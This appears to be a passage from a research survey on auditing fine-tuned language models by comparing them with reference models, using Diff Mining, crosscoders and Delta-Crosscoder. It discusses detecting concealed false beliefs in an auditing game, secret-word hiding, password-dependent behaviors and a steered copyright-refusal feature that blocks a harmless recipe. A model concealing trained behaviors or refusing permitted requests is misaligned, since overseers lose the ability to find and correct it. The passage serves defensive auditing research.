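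Other studies apply only some of these safeguards. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) generated 60 hypotheses at a time and kept those with a p-value below 0.001. On fresh data, an average of only 0.06 false hypotheses per batch would pass that threshold, but the filter used the same part of the data as the examples from which the hypotheses were generated.

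Kempf and colleagues use fresh prompts but don't correct for multiple tests. However, they report how often a hypothesis applies separately from how often it is right, which lets a reader judge the evidence. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of 500 prompts and is always right makes 50 correct predictions out of 50, which is very unlikely by chance. One that always applies and is right 55% of the time makes 275 correct predictions out of 500. Its p-value is about 0.014, which would not pass a Bonferroni correction for even four hypotheses. An earlier measure, the share of right predictions minus the share of wrong ones, gives both hypotheses the same score of 0.1. The evidence that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives harmful advice is strong, because all 17 predictions were correct, even though the hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of prompts.

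### Comparing token scores on unrelated text

An auditor who can read both models' logits can look for changes in tokens that neither model would normally produce. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the reference model and the updated model on ordinary web text and subtract the reference model's logits from the updated model's at every position. They list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists. They recommend using 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each. The two models must share a vocabulary.

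One experiment used a small Qwen model trained on false claims about baking cakes, such as that bakers should use frozen butter. On web text with no particular connection to baking, the logit for "cake" was higher than in the original model at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. For comparison, the logit for "Applied" rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average.

A logit increase of 2.94 makes an unlikely token about 19 times as probable. If its probability rises from one in a million to 19 in a million, an auditor who samples text has to read about 50,000 tokens, on average, to see it once. The change adds only about 0.00004 nats to the KL divergence at that position. An auditor who can read the logits sees the change immediately and can tell that it isn't noise because it recurs at nearly every position.

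The size of the difference between two models' predictions is a poorer guide to what changed. Kempf and colleagues also searched for the positions where the two Gemini versions had the highest KL divergence relative to their entropy, and sampled 20 continuations from each version there. The continuations differed mostly in formatting, such as whether the model put one or two dollar signs around a formula. KL gives most weight to likely tokens, and two models can assign very different probabilities to formatting tokens without differing in anything an auditor cares about.

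Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between two models' internal activations over unrelated text and translates the result into tokens. They mixed the cake documents with varying amounts of ordinary text, from none to twice the amount of cake documents. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL in every mixture. An AI agent that could question both models also guessed the purpose of the training better with Diff Mining's tokens than with ADL's.

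An auditing game provided a harder test. Researchers had trained a model first to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of AI reward models, which score answers during training, and then to conceal those beliefs. Human teams needed many hours on the original game, and not all succeeded. On a copy built from Llama 3.3 70B, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, was among the 100 tokens with the largest increases at 14.9% of positions, compared with less than 0.1% for a random token.

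The tokens give the topic of a belief but not its content. "Chocolate" points to recipes, but an auditor would have to question the model to learn that it believes reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is unsuitable. Some matches may also be coincidental. "Math" and "Tech" count as discoveries because two of the 52 beliefs concern mathematics and technology, but both words could easily appear on the list for an unrelated update. Running the method on such an update and counting the matches would show how many to expect by chance.

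### Learning a shared dictionary

With access to activations, an auditor can train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both models. It reads the activations of P and Q on the same text and encodes them as a short list of active features. Two decoders then use this list to reconstruct each model's activations. Every feature i has a direction in each model, and the lengths of these directions, d_P and d_Q, show which model uses the feature more:

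R = d_P / (d_P + d_Q)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to P. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts that activate it most. They also "steer" the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, and observe how its answers change.

An ordinary crosscoder has to reconstruct both models with few active features, so it tends to learn features the models share and miss those found in only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two other designs but usually produced more false positives.

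Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared models with different architectures, which most earlier methods could not do. Between Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it led to more truthful answers. An ordinary crosscoder found only one version of this feature, and it was less exclusive to Qwen. Earlier research had led them to expect political differences, but they were surprised when a second comparison found a feature that controls refusals over copyright in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. When they strengthened it, the model declined on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

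These are selected successes. The dictionary had 131,072 features, and most of those assigned to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. A language model first picked out the features whose descriptions sounded concerning. The results also depended on chance in training, since the Communist Party feature appeared with all three random seeds but the American exceptionalism feature with only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and testing whatever it finds separately. They also report that it can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, which is the usual case in an audit.

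Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address that case. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder loses almost nothing by ignoring it. They therefore add a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(a_P − a_Q) − (D_P − D_Q) z‖²

Here a_P and a_Q are the activations, D_P and D_Q are the decoders, and z contains only features that the crosscoder doesn't treat as shared. The training text includes answers that each model generated and both models processed, so that differences between the models are easier to detect.

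Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had given these models false beliefs, harmful habits, a secret word to hide or a preference for cats. For each model, the researchers examined the three features weighted most towards the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if steering with one of these features and the texts that activated it most both linked it to the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. Two ordinary crosscoders succeeded on four each by the paper's count, although the paper lists five for one of them.

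Ten successes out of ten put the success rate above 74% at 95% confidence, but only for models like these. By default, the training text also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor rarely has. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving that data out made no qualitative difference. In a separate comparison, a language model guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from the features and the steered answers. Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as ADL on three kinds of model and worse on the kind with a preference for cats.

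They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature not treated as shared, and none of the features had an effect when used for steering. This is good evidence that the method doesn't find false differences between identical models. But the test doesn't show how many irrelevant features would stand out after a harmless update, which is the more common situation.

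*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that a typical autoencoder has 32,000 features and that researchers often pick out the ones that look meaningful. Even if all of them were irrelevant, about 1,600 would pass a test at the 5% level. The paper controls the share of false discoveries with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that mimic their correlations but carry no information of their own about the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

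### Whether more access gets around the sampling limits

An auditor who can see probabilities and activations learns more from each prompt than one who sees only text, as the "cake" example shows, and does not have to wait for a rare token to appear. The limits on samples described earlier still apply, because the auditor has to choose the texts on which to compare the models, and those texts are a sample.

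In the auditing game, one false belief was that reward models favor Spanish answers that mention a color. Color words were prominent on Diff Mining's list when Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text, but not when they used their usual web text. A set of school mathematics problems exposed another belief, about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't be sure of including the right kind of text.

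Diff Mining works on unrelated text because fine-tuning on cakes makes cake words more likely everywhere. No theorem guarantees this effect, and a behavior that depends on a password might not affect the logits on ordinary text. Kempf and colleagues think access to internals could still help in cases like the Gemma model, whose assumption about the user rarely appears in its answers, but they didn't test this.

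The meaning of a feature is also uncertain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current dictionary methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

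Steering gives some evidence about a feature's effect but doesn't prove that the feature is new. Kassem and colleagues found that the original model, steered with the "cake" feature, also endorsed the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model could therefore already represent the claim in some form. Steering also doesn't show how often the updated model uses the feature in ordinary answers, which the auditor has to measure from outputs.

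### Narrow test models and real updates

Most of the successes above come from models fine-tuned on a single subject. According to Kocher and colleagues, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the paper that introduced ADL, argues that such models are unrealistically easy to detect. A company usually trains an update on many kinds of data, so an unwanted behavior may come from a small part of it. When the cake documents were mixed with ordinary text, ADL's performance declined. Diff Mining kept its lead, but even the hardest mixture it was tested on was one-third cake documents.

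Results on less artificial comparisons are weaker. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, the hypotheses had an average accuracy above 87% for the two fine-tuned models. For the two versions of Gemini, the average was 63% with the simple method and 72% with the autoencoder. In the auditing game, which involved 52 beliefs and deliberate concealment, Diff Mining found traces of about a third of the beliefs.

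Large changes can be easy to find. When Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama 70B model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". But that training had changed the model's general reasoning, and anyone who read a few answers would have noticed. A better test of an auditing method would hide a small, known change inside a broad update. Researchers could add a few hundred examples of one unwanted behavior to an ordinary fine-tuning set, then train one model with them and another without. They would count how often the method finds the behavior in the first model and how often it falsely reports it in the second.
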